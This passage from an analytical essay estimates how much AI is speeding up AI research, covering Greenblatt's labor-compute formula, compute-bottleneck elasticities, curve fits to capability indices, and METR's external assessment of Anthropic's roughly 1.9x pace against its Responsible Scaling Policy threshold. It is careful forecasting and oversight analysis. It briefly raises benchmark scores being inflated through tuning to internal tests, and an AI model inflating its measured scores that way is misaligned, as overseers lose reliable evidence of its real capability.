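| 10 billion tokens of web text, read twice | 45.5% |
| 10 billion tokens of web text, plus continuations written by a model | 46.2% |
| 20 billion different tokens of web text | 46.2% |
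| Web text plus BeyondWeb's rewritten text | 50.4% |

Simple continuations made up for the missing half of the web text, and BeyondWeb's more careful rewriting worked better than having all of it. But DatologyAI notes that the model that wrote the continuations was trained on far more than 20 billion tokens, so it may have added knowledge from outside the experiment. The result shows that a model trained on a great deal of text can help a new model that has little, but not what happens when the best models have already been trained on nearly all the available text.

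Other results count against a hard limit. Niklaus and colleagues replaced half of a high-quality dataset with rewritten versions of low-quality pages, and the score rose from 11.8 to 13.0, so pages that developers used to throw away can become useful. The best mixtures in their tests were 60–80% synthetic, or 1.5 to 4 synthetic tokens for each real one. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* found that, when real text was scarce, training on synthetic text based on it worked significantly better than repeating it, and the advantage remained after instruction tuning.

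Developers can expand the supply of training text much further, at least in token count. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026), a model rewrites each document many times as an encyclopedia article. The original documents average 1,243 tokens and the rewrites 708, so ten rewrites of each would turn 1 million tokens of real text into about 6.7 million, including the originals. The extra 5.7 million tokens are useful only to the extent that the new wording teaches the model being trained something that training on the originals again wouldn't.

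Some kinds of synthetic data fail that test. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* found that even when natural text was scarce, a model learned more from rereading it than from spending the same compute on artificial data. Most of that artificial data came from simple rules, so the result doesn't contradict the gains from rewritten web pages. Researchers have to hold compute fixed in these comparisons because the same artificial data could look helpful when they added it on top of the normal training budget.

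Reinforcement learning needs good tasks with reliable checks, which are scarce and which more web pages won't directly provide. AI can produce large numbers of math and coding tasks because a computer can verify the answers. Tasks that teach a model to choose promising research directions are harder to write, because finding out whether a choice was right may take months and may require a lot of compute. Data could therefore remain plentiful for the parts of AI research that models already do well but scarce for the parts that people still do.

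## From faster researchers to faster progress

A shortage of good data or of computing power for experiments could prevent faster researchers from producing much faster progress. The shortage of computing power plays a larger part in most models of AI research. Forecasters use these models to estimate how much faster a company's AI systems should improve for a given researcher uplift.

### Labor and experiment compute

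In Redwood Research's April essay, Greenblatt starts from a simple case. Suppose everyone at a company worked X times faster and the company also had X times as much experiment compute. It would get X times as much research done per month, so software progress would go X times as fast. If only one of the two increases, the gain is smaller. Greenblatt's formula for this is

$$S = U^{0.55} \times E^{0.45}$$

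where $S$ is the speedup of software progress, $U$ is researcher uplift and $E$ is the increase in experiment compute. The exponents are his best guesses, and they add up to 1 so that the simple case works out.

If experiment compute stays the same, $E$ is 1 and $S = U^{0.55}$. Doubling the speed of software progress then takes an uplift of $2^{1/0.55}$, or about 3.5x. Kwa took Anthropic's eightfold increase in code at face value, which gave him an uplift of 2.83x, and used the formula to calculate a speedup of 1.77x.

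The uplift needed to double software progress depends heavily on the exponents. Greenblatt also considers 0.7 for labor and 0.3 for compute "somewhat plausible", as well as the reverse. The required uplift would be 2.7x with a labor exponent of 0.7 and 10x with 0.3.

### Adding training compute

Cotra worked backwards from METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace had doubled to work out how much faster the researchers must be if AI was the cause. Her calculation has an extra step for growth in training compute, which faster researchers don't speed up.

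Suppose a company's models gain 12 points a year on some index, 8 from software progress and 4 from growth in training compute. To gain 24 points a year with the same growth in training compute, the company needs 20 from software, 2.5 times as many as before.

More generally, let $s$ be the yearly gain from software, $c$ the yearly gain from training compute, and $f = s/(s+c)$ software's share of past progress. To double the total, software has to supply its old gain plus another $s + c$. The required speedup of software progress is therefore

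$$\frac{s + (s + c)}{s} = 1 + \frac{1}{f} = \frac{1+f}{f}$$

Doubling the overall pace of AI progress through software alone would require software progress to be 2.5x as fast if software provided two thirds of past progress, as Greenblatt assumes, and 3x as fast if it provided half. Cotra also estimates about 2.5x to 3x, but widens the range to 2x to 3x because the pace may not have quite doubled and AI may not have caused all of the increase.

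She assumes that labor and experiment compute are about equally important, which makes both exponents 0.5. Software progress then speeds up by the square root of researcher uplift, so a 2x speedup requires 4x uplift and a 3x speedup requires 9x.

Kwa's 3.5x and Cotra's 4x to 9x differ mainly because they answer different questions:

| What doubles | Software speedup needed | Uplift needed, labor exponent 0.55 | Uplift needed, labor exponent 0.5 |
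|---|---|---|---|
| Software progress only | 2x | 3.5x | 4x |
| Overall pace, if software was two thirds of past progress | 2.5x | 5.3x | 6.3x |
| Overall pace, if software was half of past progress | 3x | 7.4x | 9x |

Using 0.55 instead of 0.5 makes a fairly small difference, while including training compute can double the answer. Kwa compares his 3.5x with Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration, but that threshold applies to the overall pace of progress. Reaching it would take about 5.3x by Greenblatt's figures.

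Lifland and colleagues read METR's report as implying that AI has made overall progress 1.7 times as fast, which they call a much bigger deal than making employees 1.7 times as productive. The same arithmetic explains why, since with Greenblatt's constants, speeding up overall progress that much would require making employees about 3.7 times as productive.

### Ideas get harder to find

Researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so each further gain takes more work. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use a standard way of writing this down. If $A$ is the quality of a company's algorithms and $F$ is its research effort, meaning labor and experiment compute combined, then algorithms improve at the rate

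$$\frac{\dot{A}}{A} = \theta A^{\phi - 1} F^{\lambda}$$

Here $\theta$ is a constant, and $\lambda$ is below 1 if people working at the same time partly duplicate one another's work. When $\phi$ is below 1, ideas get harder to find, and a company that keeps its effort constant improves its algorithms more and more slowly.

Before AI contributed much, companies avoided this slowdown by hiring people and buying chips. Cotra points out that a company progressing faster also uses up the easy ideas faster. If it keeps hiring and buying chips at the old rate, the uplift from AI has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. She therefore raises her estimate of today's uplift from 4x–9x to perhaps 10x, after several months of faster progress.

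How much to add depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find. Economists summarize this with the ratio $r = \lambda/(1-\phi)$. To hold a steady rate of progress, a company has to increase its effort in proportion to $A^{1/r}$, so a lower $r$ means that ideas get harder to find more quickly. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 from three subfields of AI research. (Values above 1 also matter for whether progress could run away, a separate question.)

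Suppose $r$ is 1.5, $\lambda$ is 1, and software progress normally triples a company's effective compute each year. Suppose AI then makes software progress 2.5 times as fast, which requires an uplift of 6.3x if labor and experiment compute have equal exponents. Three months later, the company's algorithms are about 1.5 times as good as they would have been at the old pace. Keeping up the new pace now takes about 1.3 times as much effort, on top of the usual growth in staff and chips. If all of the extra effort has to come from labor, uplift must rise by a factor of $1.3^2$, or about 1.7, to 11x. After six months, uplift would have to be about 19x.

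Cotra's 10x is therefore reasonable if the faster pace is recent, but too low under these assumptions if AI has sustained it for half a year. Greenblatt deliberately excludes this effect from the 5.3x figure, which is the uplift needed at the moment the pace doubles.

The effect also means that progress would speed up by less than one of Kwa's projections suggests. He says compute is tripling every year, which by Greenblatt's formula raises research effort by a factor of $3^{0.45}$, or about 1.6. If compute grew eightfold in two years while researcher uplift reached 3.5x, effort would be 5.1 times as large, which Kwa describes as research progress going 5.1 times as fast. But growth in compute has so far helped keep progress steady as ideas got harder to find, so much of the 5.1x would only keep it steady.

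### Does experiment compute stay the same?

Holding experiment compute fixed makes it easier to isolate the effect of AI, but a company has good reason to buy more chips when its researchers become much faster. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that Anthropic had a strong incentive to increase its experiment compute in proportion to researcher uplift. If it did, AI would account for less than half of the acceleration, instead of METR's figure of 80%.

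With Greenblatt's constants, if AI made researchers 2.5 times as fast and they also had 2.5 times as much compute for experiments, software progress would be 2.5 times as fast and the overall pace would double. Faster researchers alone would raise the overall pace to 1.44 times its original level, so AI would have caused 44% of the increase. Without the extra compute, researchers would need to be 5.3 times as fast to double the pace.

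Lorica reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, but this doesn't answer Tadepalli's argument, which is about experiment compute. A better reply is that Anthropic may have bought the extra chips because AI had enabled its researchers to use them. In that case, without AI, the company would have had neither the faster researchers nor the extra chips, so AI deserves some of the credit for both. Whether to include the chips' contribution in AI's speedup depends on what the estimate is for. Tadepalli suggests that regulators should consider restricting experiment compute, and anyone deciding whether to do so needs to know how much the chips contributed, regardless of why the company bought them.

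AI can also reduce the compute available for experiments, because agents run on chips too. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats the compute that runs AI workers as a separate research input, which a company can also run short of. If a fifth of the chips that used to run experiments ran agents instead, Kwa's 2.83x uplift would speed up software progress by 1.6x instead of 1.77x.

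### How far can labor replace experiments?

Greenblatt's formula is a Cobb-Douglas function, so it assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between labor and experiment compute. If the true elasticity is higher, researchers can largely make up for a lack of chips, for example by designing better experiments or choosing more carefully which ones to run. If it is lower, the number of chips limits how fast software can progress, however fast the researchers become.

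Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate the elasticity from how AI companies responded to prices. When chips get cheaper relative to wages, a company that can easily replace people with chips will buy many more chips per employee. A company that needs the two in fixed proportion will barely change its mix. Their equation is

$$\ln \frac{K}{H} = \sigma \ln \frac{w}{p} + \text{constant}$$

where $K$ is experiment compute, $H$ is the number of staff, $w$ is the average wage, $p$ is the price of compute and $\sigma$ is the elasticity. They used 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

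The estimated elasticity of substitution between labor and compute was 2.58, which would make them good substitutes. But Whitfill and Wu worried that researchers may need experiments close in size to the largest training runs, which use more compute every year. When they replaced raw compute with the number of near-frontier experiments, the estimate was −0.10. A negative elasticity makes no sense in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that faster researchers achieve nothing extra without more experiments.

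The two answers come from the same trend, a fall in wages as a share of what companies spent on research. If the input is raw compute, chips were getting cheaper, and companies bought so much more compute that they must have been using it in place of people. If the input is near-frontier experiments, these were getting more expensive because training runs grew faster than chip prices fell, and companies spent more on them because people couldn't replace them.

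We can't tell from the data which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for experiment compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant in their data, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. The first estimate isn't very stable either. It fell to 1.49 when they used only data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 when they calculated compute prices differently. They describe the results of these checks as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below 1, where there is a ceiling. On the other hand, adding training compute to the equation completely changed the answer, which shouldn't have happened if raw compute were the right measure.

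The table shows what several elasticities would mean for software progress if experiment compute stayed fixed and labor and compute had equal weight:

| Elasticity | Speedup with 4x uplift | With 10x | With 100x | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 (Whitfill and Wu, raw compute) | 2.3x | 4.6x | 35x | None |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 2.0x | 3.2x | 10x | None |
| 0.83 | 1.9x | 2.8x | 6.0x | 32x |
| 0.71 | 1.8x | 2.4x | 3.9x | 5.7x |
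| 0 (close to Whitfill and Wu, near-frontier experiments) | 1x | 1x | 1x | 1x |

At an uplift of 4x, the first four rows give similar values. Unless the true elasticity is close to zero, the dispute over it therefore matters much less for estimating today's pace than for forecasting what happens when AI does nearly all the research. The bottom row also assumes that labor and compute were in balance before AI arrived. A company with more chips than its staff could use would gain from faster researchers until the chips ran short.

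### The dispute over compute bottlenecks

The elasticity of 0.71 in the table is close to an estimate for American manufacturing, which Epoch AI used to argue that a shortage of compute could soon halt an acceleration driven by software alone. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) replies that a manufacturing estimate is weak evidence about AI research. Economists usually estimate the elasticity where the ratio of labor to capital varies only about twofold, and where the extra workers are no smarter or faster than the existing ones. The elasticity also tends to be higher over longer periods, perhaps because people reorganize their work around whatever has become plentiful. Forethought thinks a ceiling below 10x is implausible for AI research, because abundant labor could do so much to shrink experiments, stop failed ones early and make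 code more efficient. It considers an elasticity between 0.83 and 1 most likely.

Forethought also argues that a company can run more experiments without more chips. If better algorithms halve the compute needed to train a model of a given ability, the company can run twice as many experiments on models of that ability. Whitfill and Wu's second version rules this out, because the same algorithms also make the largest training runs more capable, and researchers still need experiments nearly as large as those runs.

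The question is whether researchers need near-frontier experiments. Forethought, writing before Whitfill and Wu published their estimates, observed that the largest training runs had grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of possible near-frontier experiments had fallen for a decade. If these experiments were a strict bottleneck, software progress should have slowed, and Forethought says it didn't. This is a strong objection to an elasticity of zero but a weaker one to a value like 0.7, because companies were also hiring many more researchers, whose extra labor could have partly made up for the decline in experiments.

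Small experiments are an adequate substitute only if their results carry over to large models. As the tests of training data showed, they sometimes do. But Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* notes that some innovations pay off only at a larger training scale. Researchers limited to small experiments could miss those improvements or wrongly reject them. Epoch AI calls the case for a compute bottleneck suggestive, but it calls the empirical evidence shaky.

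More recent evidence from inside a company counts somewhat against the bottleneck already being severe. In 11 weeks of work on Anthropic, METR found nothing obvious that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, according to Lorica. This finding is compatible with an elasticity well below 1. At 0.71, a company whose uplift rose from 4x to 10x would still see software progress rise from 1.8x to 2.4x.

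### Bottlenecks among tasks

Like compute, the tasks that AI can't do may hold up the rest of the research. Jones (2025) argues in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* that AI's effect on any field of research depends on the share of tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are.

Suppose a project has ten tasks that each need one day of work. If AI does five of them ten times as fast, the project takes 5.5 days instead of 10, a speedup of 1.8x. If a better model does the same five tasks a hundred times as fast, the project still takes 5.05 days, a speedup of 2x. But if people find a way to use the original model for three more tasks, the project takes 2.8 days, a speedup of 3.6x.

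This example has the strongest possible bottleneck, because every project needs all ten tasks in fixed proportion. A Cobb-Douglas function has weaker bottlenecks, and the results look different:

| What AI does | Speedup if tasks come in fixed proportion | Speedup with Cobb-Douglas |
|---|---|---|
| Half the tasks, 10x as fast | 1.8x | 3.2x |
| Half the tasks, 100x as fast | 2.0x | 10x |
| 80% of the tasks, 10x as fast | 3.6x | 6.3x |

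When bottlenecks are strong, extending AI to more tasks helps far more than making it better at the tasks it already does, but a large enough gain in skill can matter more when bottlenecks are weak.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) makes a similar distinction between AI that does the same research with less compute and AI that takes over tasks only people could do before. Many of the usual measurements, such as how much faster a model makes a piece of code run, test skill at tasks AI can already do. Those scores could improve for years while research barely sped up. Research could also speed up suddenly when AI takes over a task that had been a bottleneck. If tasks must be done in fixed proportion and AI is ten times as fast as people, increasing the share of tasks AI does from 80% to 90% raises the speedup from 3.6x to 5.3x, and automating the last 10% raises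 it to 10x.

A single figure for today's researcher uplift doesn't show how much a better model would help. Two companies might both have an uplift of 2x, one because AI does half the work almost instantly and the other because AI makes every task twice as fast. A better model would help the second company a great deal, but it would hardly help the first unless the model could take on new tasks.

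### What one uplift figure allows

Suppose we knew for certain that researcher uplift at a company was 4x. The pace of progress would still depend on the exponents, on software's share of past progress, and on what happened to experiment compute:

| Assumption about experiments | Software progress | Overall pace, software half of past progress | Overall pace, software two thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
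| Elasticity of 0, compute fixed | 1x | 1x | 1x |
| Labor exponent 0.3, compute fixed | 1.5x | 1.3x | 1.3x |
| Labor exponent 0.55, compute fixed | 2.1x | 1.6x | 1.8x |
| Labor exponent 0.7, compute fixed | 2.6x | 1.8x | 2.1x |
| Experiment compute also grows 4x | 4x | 2.5x | 3.0x |

The top row is hard to believe, for the reasons Forethought gives, and the bottom row includes the effect of the extra chips. That leaves a range of about 1.3x to 2.1x for the effect of faster researchers alone. A company at the low end might not notice the difference in its results for some time, while one at the high end would have passed Anthropic's threshold. All of these speedups are for when the uplift first arrives, and they would shrink as ideas got harder to find unless the uplift kept growing.

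The range is much wider when we infer the uplift from the overall pace. If AI has doubled the pace with experiment compute fixed, the uplift could be as low as 3.7x (with a labor exponent of 0.7 and software providing two thirds of past progress) or as high as 39x (with an exponent of 0.3 and software providing half). In April 2026, Anthropic said that doubling its pace would take an uplift about ten times as large as the one it observed. Since its staff had reported 4x, this implied about 40x. Redwood Research was very skeptical, thinking that 40x would much more than double the pace. The figure fits the formula only with constants at the cautious end of what Greenblatt himself considers plausible. A doubled pace is therefore consistent both with the 4x that staff reported in March and with more than three times the 12x that they reported in autumn.

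## Signs of acceleration in capability scores

Another way to estimate how much AI speeds up AI research is to look at the models researchers produce rather than at the researchers themselves. If AI speeds up research enough to matter, a company's models should improve faster than they used to. This approach needs no assumption about how labor and compute combine, because any bottleneck will already have slowed the models' progress.

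The analyst starts by plotting each model's score against its release date and fitting a line. The slope is the pace of progress in points per year. To look for acceleration, the analyst lets the line bend at some date $t_0$:

$$y = a + bt + d \cdot \max(0,\; t - t_0)$$

Here $y$ is the score, $b$ is the old pace and $b + d$ is the new one, so progress has sped up by a factor of $(b+d)/b$. For example, if the pace goes from 15 points a year to 30, the factor is 2. Finding out what caused the bend takes evidence from outside the plot, such as records of computing power and hiring.

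### What a point is worth

We can compare two slopes only if a point means the same thing at the top of the scale as at the bottom. A math index in Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) shows where such a scale comes from. Epoch AI used item response theory, a method from educational testing, in which the probability that model $i$ answers question $j$ correctly is

$$P_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_j(\theta_i - b_j)}}$$

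where $\theta_i$ is the model's ability, $b_j$ is the question's difficulty and $a_j$ is how sharply the question separates stronger models from weaker ones. A computer finds the abilities and difficulties that best match the pattern of right and wrong answers, and Epoch AI then rescales the abilities into index points.

Suppose every question is equally hard and $a_j$ is 1. In one year the best model goes from 50% to 60% correct, a gain of 0.41 units of ability. In a later year the best model goes from 90% to 95%, a gain of 0.75. Progress seems to have sped up 1.8x. But if we replace the logistic curve with the cumulative normal distribution, which has almost the same shape, the same scores give a speedup of 1.4x. Choices that hardly matter in the middle of the scale can matter a lot near the top, where the newest models are.

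The scores are also uncertain. On Epoch AI's list of record ECI scores, the December 2024 version of Gemini 2.0 Flash has 135.2 points, with a range from 124.3 to 136.9. That range spans 12.6 points, while the record for non-reasoning models rose by 7 points between May 2024 and February 2025. An analyst therefore needs many models or a long period to measure a slope well.

### Epoch AI's comparison of curves

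In April 2026, Epoch AI looked for acceleration in four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizons, the math index, and an index based on WeirdML V2, a test in which models write machine-learning code. Epoch AI took the logarithm of the time horizons so that steady exponential growth would appear as a straight line.

Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure. The simplest was a straight line, which would mean no acceleration. Another used two separate lines, one for reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer, and one for all other models. A third was a line with one bend, placed wherever it fitted best. Several others were curves that get steadily steeper, the most extreme being a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a particular date.

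Flexible curves usually fit past data better than simple ones, even when the extra flexibility captures only noise. Epoch AI therefore tested each curve on models left out of the fit. For the ECI, it fitted the curves to scores up to June 2024, predicted the later scores, and recorded the errors, then added the next model and repeated the process. The main comparison used the errors over the following six months.

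Epoch AI also checked whether removing one model, or one block of dates, would change which curve fit best, and it repeated the analysis with different rules for choosing models. In one version, it filled in the days between record-setting models with a sloping line, because otherwise a developer that releases models more often can seem to be progressing faster.

Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, and separate lines for reasoning models and other models predicted those three best. Reasoning models had a one-off jump in performance and then improved roughly two to three times as fast as other models. Several other accelerating curves did well on individual measures, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate.

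Reasoning models arrived in 2024, probably too early for AI doing AI research to have caused the acceleration. At Anthropic, for example, the amount of code merged per engineer was still flat that year. Epoch AI notes that, within a few months, developers started using more reinforcement learning, and models started writing out their reasoning and using more compute to answer each question. People could have made all of these changes without much help from AI, so capability growth can double or triple for reasons that have little to do with a feedback loop.

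WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools, unlike the conditions that recent reinforcement learning has focused on. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so it might have missed a change in the trend. The measures that did show acceleration mostly cover programming and math, where a computer can check the answers. The same speedup may not have occurred in work that is harder to grade, which includes much of AI research.

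### A bend without any acceleration

A total's growth rate can also rise when none of its parts' growth rates do. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, gives an example from revenue. The combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the combined growth rate rose as Anthropic's share of the total increased.

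The growth of two companies' combined revenue can accelerate even if each company grows at a constant rate. If one grows 3.5-fold every year and the other tenfold, and the faster one starts with a tenth of the combined revenue, the total grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third.

Record scores can also accelerate when no single developer's scores do. Suppose one developer's models start at 150 points and gain 12 a year, while a rival's start at 144 and gain 18. The rival takes the lead after a year, and from then on the record rises 1.5 times as fast. A plot of only the world's best model at each date would bend upward, although each developer improved at a constant rate. Studying one developer at a time avoids this problem but leaves fewer models to analyze.

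### The jump at Mythos Preview

Anthropic's scores on its own index, AECI, rose in a nearly straight line until the company announced Mythos Preview in April 2026. Anthropic then estimated the change in slope by letting the line bend at different earlier models. The essay *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* discusses two of these estimates:

| Where the line bends | Pace before, points per year | Pace after | Speedup |
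|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86x |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28x |

The two rows differ so much because one new model determines most of the slope after the bend. Opus 4.6 came out two months before Mythos Preview, and dividing a large gain by a sixth of a year gives a very high annual pace. If the bend is at Opus 4.5, the same gain is spread over a longer period.

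Even the size of the gain is uncertain. At 4.28 times the old pace, two months would bring as much progress as about 8.6 months did before. But the essay's readings of Anthropic's graph are roughly 153 for Opus 4.6 and 161 for Mythos Preview, and a gain of 8 points would previously have taken about six months. The two estimates may differ because a fitted line need not pass exactly through either model's score.

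Mythos Preview may also have been unusually large. According to a leak cited in the essay, it belonged to a new tier of models bigger than Opus. The essay's rough guess is that its training took around 10²⁷ calculations, which would match the long-run trend for frontier models but could be above Anthropic's own trend. If so, the pace might fall again once Anthropic's training compute returned to its usual path. The essay also suggests that Anthropic may have optimized its models more heavily for its internal benchmarks, which would inflate their scores on those benchmarks compared with independent tests.

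Later models can help tell a jump from a lasting change. In the table below, an invented company gains 16 points a year. In one case, a single large model adds 6 extra points after three months and the old pace then resumes. In the other, the pace doubles and stays doubled. Each figure is the company's average pace since the start, divided by its old pace:

| Months since the start | One-off jump | Lasting change |
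|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5x | 2.0x |
| 6 | 1.75x | 2.0x |
| 12 | 1.4x | 2.0x |
| 24 | 1.2x | 2.0x |

The one-off jump looks like the larger acceleration after three months, but it has mostly faded after a year. In April, Anthropic's data were at about the stage shown in the top row.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

By autumn there were more models to examine, including some that Anthropic had not released. METR staff assessed the company from August 12 to October 29 and published their assessment on November 5. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time for just over eleven weeks. METR staff held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and staff use of AI. They also saw Anthropic's analyses of how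 much AI was speeding up its work, and a forecast of how a future model would score on certain metrics.

METR worked from records and interviews, and neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models. Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic could decline individual requests for data, but METR got more than it had expected. The data included the date each model became available to most employees, which is when it could start helping with research. With these dates, METR could place unreleased models on the same timeline as public ones.

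METR estimated that AECI scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as from March 2024 to October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5x to 2.8x). At that rate, Anthropic makes roughly as much progress in one year as it previously made in two.

This is close to the 1.86x that Anthropic calculated in April with a bend at Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. If Mythos Preview had been a one-off jump, the figure should have fallen noticeably over the following six months. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's system card for a Haiku model gave an intermediate estimate of about 1.7x, and that newer internal models raised it to 1.9x. The analyses may differ in other ways, but together they are the best public evidence that the faster pace lasted.

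Outsiders would have had trouble learning this from released models. Mowshowitz thinks that someone looking only at released models could still argue for a one-time jump at Mythos Preview with an otherwise unchanged pace, but that the internal models rule this out. METR also found a lasting change more plausible because of the internal models.

### How firm is the 1.9x?

The confidence interval includes only the uncertainty in each model's score, not uncertainty about which models to include or how to build the scale. When METR tried other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1x, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9x. Most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

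METR also got a lower figure, 1.4x, when it included models from all developers. It suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later growth look faster than it was. Alternatively, METR suggests, Anthropic may tune its models less to benchmarks than other developers do, in which case including the others could hide a real acceleration. The public evidence does not clearly favor either explanation.

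The measured acceleration also depends on the baseline. METR lists an unusually slow period before late 2025 among the reasons the true acceleration could be smaller. Its baseline also includes the arrival of reasoning models. If a company gained 8 points a year during the first half of such a baseline period and 20 points a year from then on, the baseline would average 14 points a year. Later progress would then look 1.4 times as fast, even though nothing changed when the baseline ended. This could explain part of Anthropic's 1.9x, but probably not most of it, because the company's scores had followed a nearly straight line until Mythos Preview.

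Bot Mutiny notes METR's further caution that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly *saturated*, meaning the best models get nearly everything right. A saturated test can't show further progress, so it may hide acceleration. It also means comparing models near the top of the scale, where the estimate depends most on the shape of the curve, as in the math example.

After considering AECI alongside evidence that METR could not publish, most of its team judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as in the baseline period, though 1.3x or 3x would not have surprised them. This judgment covers well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a gradable result. METR says it is uncertain how progress on these tasks relates to broader real-world ability. For example, a company could become twice as fast at raising its models' scores on such tasks without its models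 improving any faster at choosing research directions.

### Ruling out training compute

The published summaries don't explain in detail how METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but a company's compute records could settle the question.

The company from the previous section gains 12 points a year, 8 from software progress and 4 from growth in training compute. If its training compute triples every year, each tripling is worth 4 points. To double the pace to 24 points with no change in software progress, growth in compute would have to supply 16 points. That would take four triplings a year, or 81-fold annual growth in training compute. Even raising the pace by a third, to 16 points, would take two triplings a year, or ninefold growth. Anyone with access to the company's records would notice an increase of that size.

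This also weakens the explanation that Mythos Preview was simply a bigger model. One large training run can lift one score above the trend, but a sustained doubling would need compute to keep growing at the higher rate. Other explanations remain possible, such as new training methods that people devised or more compute for experiments.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI?

METR's estimate that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration is subjective, and METR calls it substantially uncertain. It applies to the pace in October 2026, not the whole year, because METR thinks factors other than AI probably played a large role when the pace first picked up in late 2025.

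Anthropic's staff also disagreed about how much of the speedup came from AI. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but that they now tried far more of them with AI. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest reason for the speedup. Brinsa adds that the 12x figure for individual productivity came from informal Slack polls in which staff voted with emoji reactions. METR treated those polls as very loose evidence.

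METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely by itself, though researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that this could change soon. Most of AI's effect so far therefore seems to come from helping people, which fits the evidence from company records that people still chose most of the ideas.

An 80% share of a doubling does not mean that AI doubled the pace. If Anthropic used to progress at 1 unit a year and now progresses at 2, AI supplies 0.8 of the extra unit. Without AI, the company would progress at 1.2 units. AI therefore makes it 2/1.2, or 1.67 times, as fast as it would otherwise be. That is close to the 1.7x that Lifland and colleagues drew from the same report. The table gives the result of the same calculation for other values:

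| Overall pace compared with the past | AI's effect if it caused 80% of the increase | AI's effect if it caused 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3x | 1.23x | 1.13x |
| 2x | 1.67x | 1.33x |
| 3x | 2.14x | 1.5x |

METR would not be surprised by any of the paces in the left column, so AI's own effect could be anywhere from modest to more than double, even before we consider the uncertainty in the bend.

The 50% column roughly matches Tadepalli's argument that AI's share falls below half if we count growth in experiment compute separately. This column gives the better estimate of what AI would have achieved without the extra chips.

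### What Anthropic withheld

Under the terms of the assessment, Anthropic could redact any information that was not already public. METR could disclose that redactions had happened and whether any finding depended heavily on them. METR reported that it was free to share its main conclusions about risk. Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence, saying it aimed to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

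METR published a table of what it could and could not discuss. The redacted items include important intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details about bottlenecks and forecasts. The estimates of algorithmic progress would be especially useful because they could show directly whether software was improving faster. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

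Outsiders can therefore examine the 1.9x more closely than any other part of the case, but it is not the main reason METR believes its conclusion. According to Cotra, METR's reasons for attributing most of the current acceleration to AI are also not public. Readers know that a group experienced in this kind of measurement saw more evidence and still settled on about 2x, but they can't check whether they would have interpreted that evidence the same way. METR itself says readers have to rely on its judgment more than would be ideal.

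Some details of the process affect how far to trust that judgment. METR took no payment from Anthropic but received free use of its models, mostly for analyzing the data. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR acknowledged that criticizing redactions could affect its future access to companies. Midway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion about it.

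Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time of the assessment, according to the Associated Press article *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). On September 12, while METR was working on the assessment, Amodei called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. Appearing to make fast progress might have helped Anthropic with investors, but the company might also have preferred not to report that it had crossed a line in its own safety policy. It is therefore unclear whether Anthropic had more reason to exaggerate the acceleration or to understate it.

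### The threshold in Anthropic's policy

That line is in the Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic describes as a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. The version that applied to these events took effect on July 8, 2026, and was still current in early December. The threshold described earlier is a doubling of the overall pace plausibly caused by AI. According to Cotra's fuller summary, the doubling can be observed or expected, and Anthropic must measure it against the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research.

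Anthropic's statements about acceleration changed considerably over seven months:

| Date in 2026 | Where | Position |
|---|---|---|
| April | Material on Mythos Preview | Doubling the pace would take about ten times the observed uplift |
| August | Public risk report | AI speeds up research significantly, but not yet twofold |
| August | Private version of that report | Central estimate just below 2x, though exceeding it is plausible |
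| Late September | System card for Opus 5.5 | A speedup of at least 1.5x |
| Early November | Share prospectus | The company "may imminently meet" the threshold |
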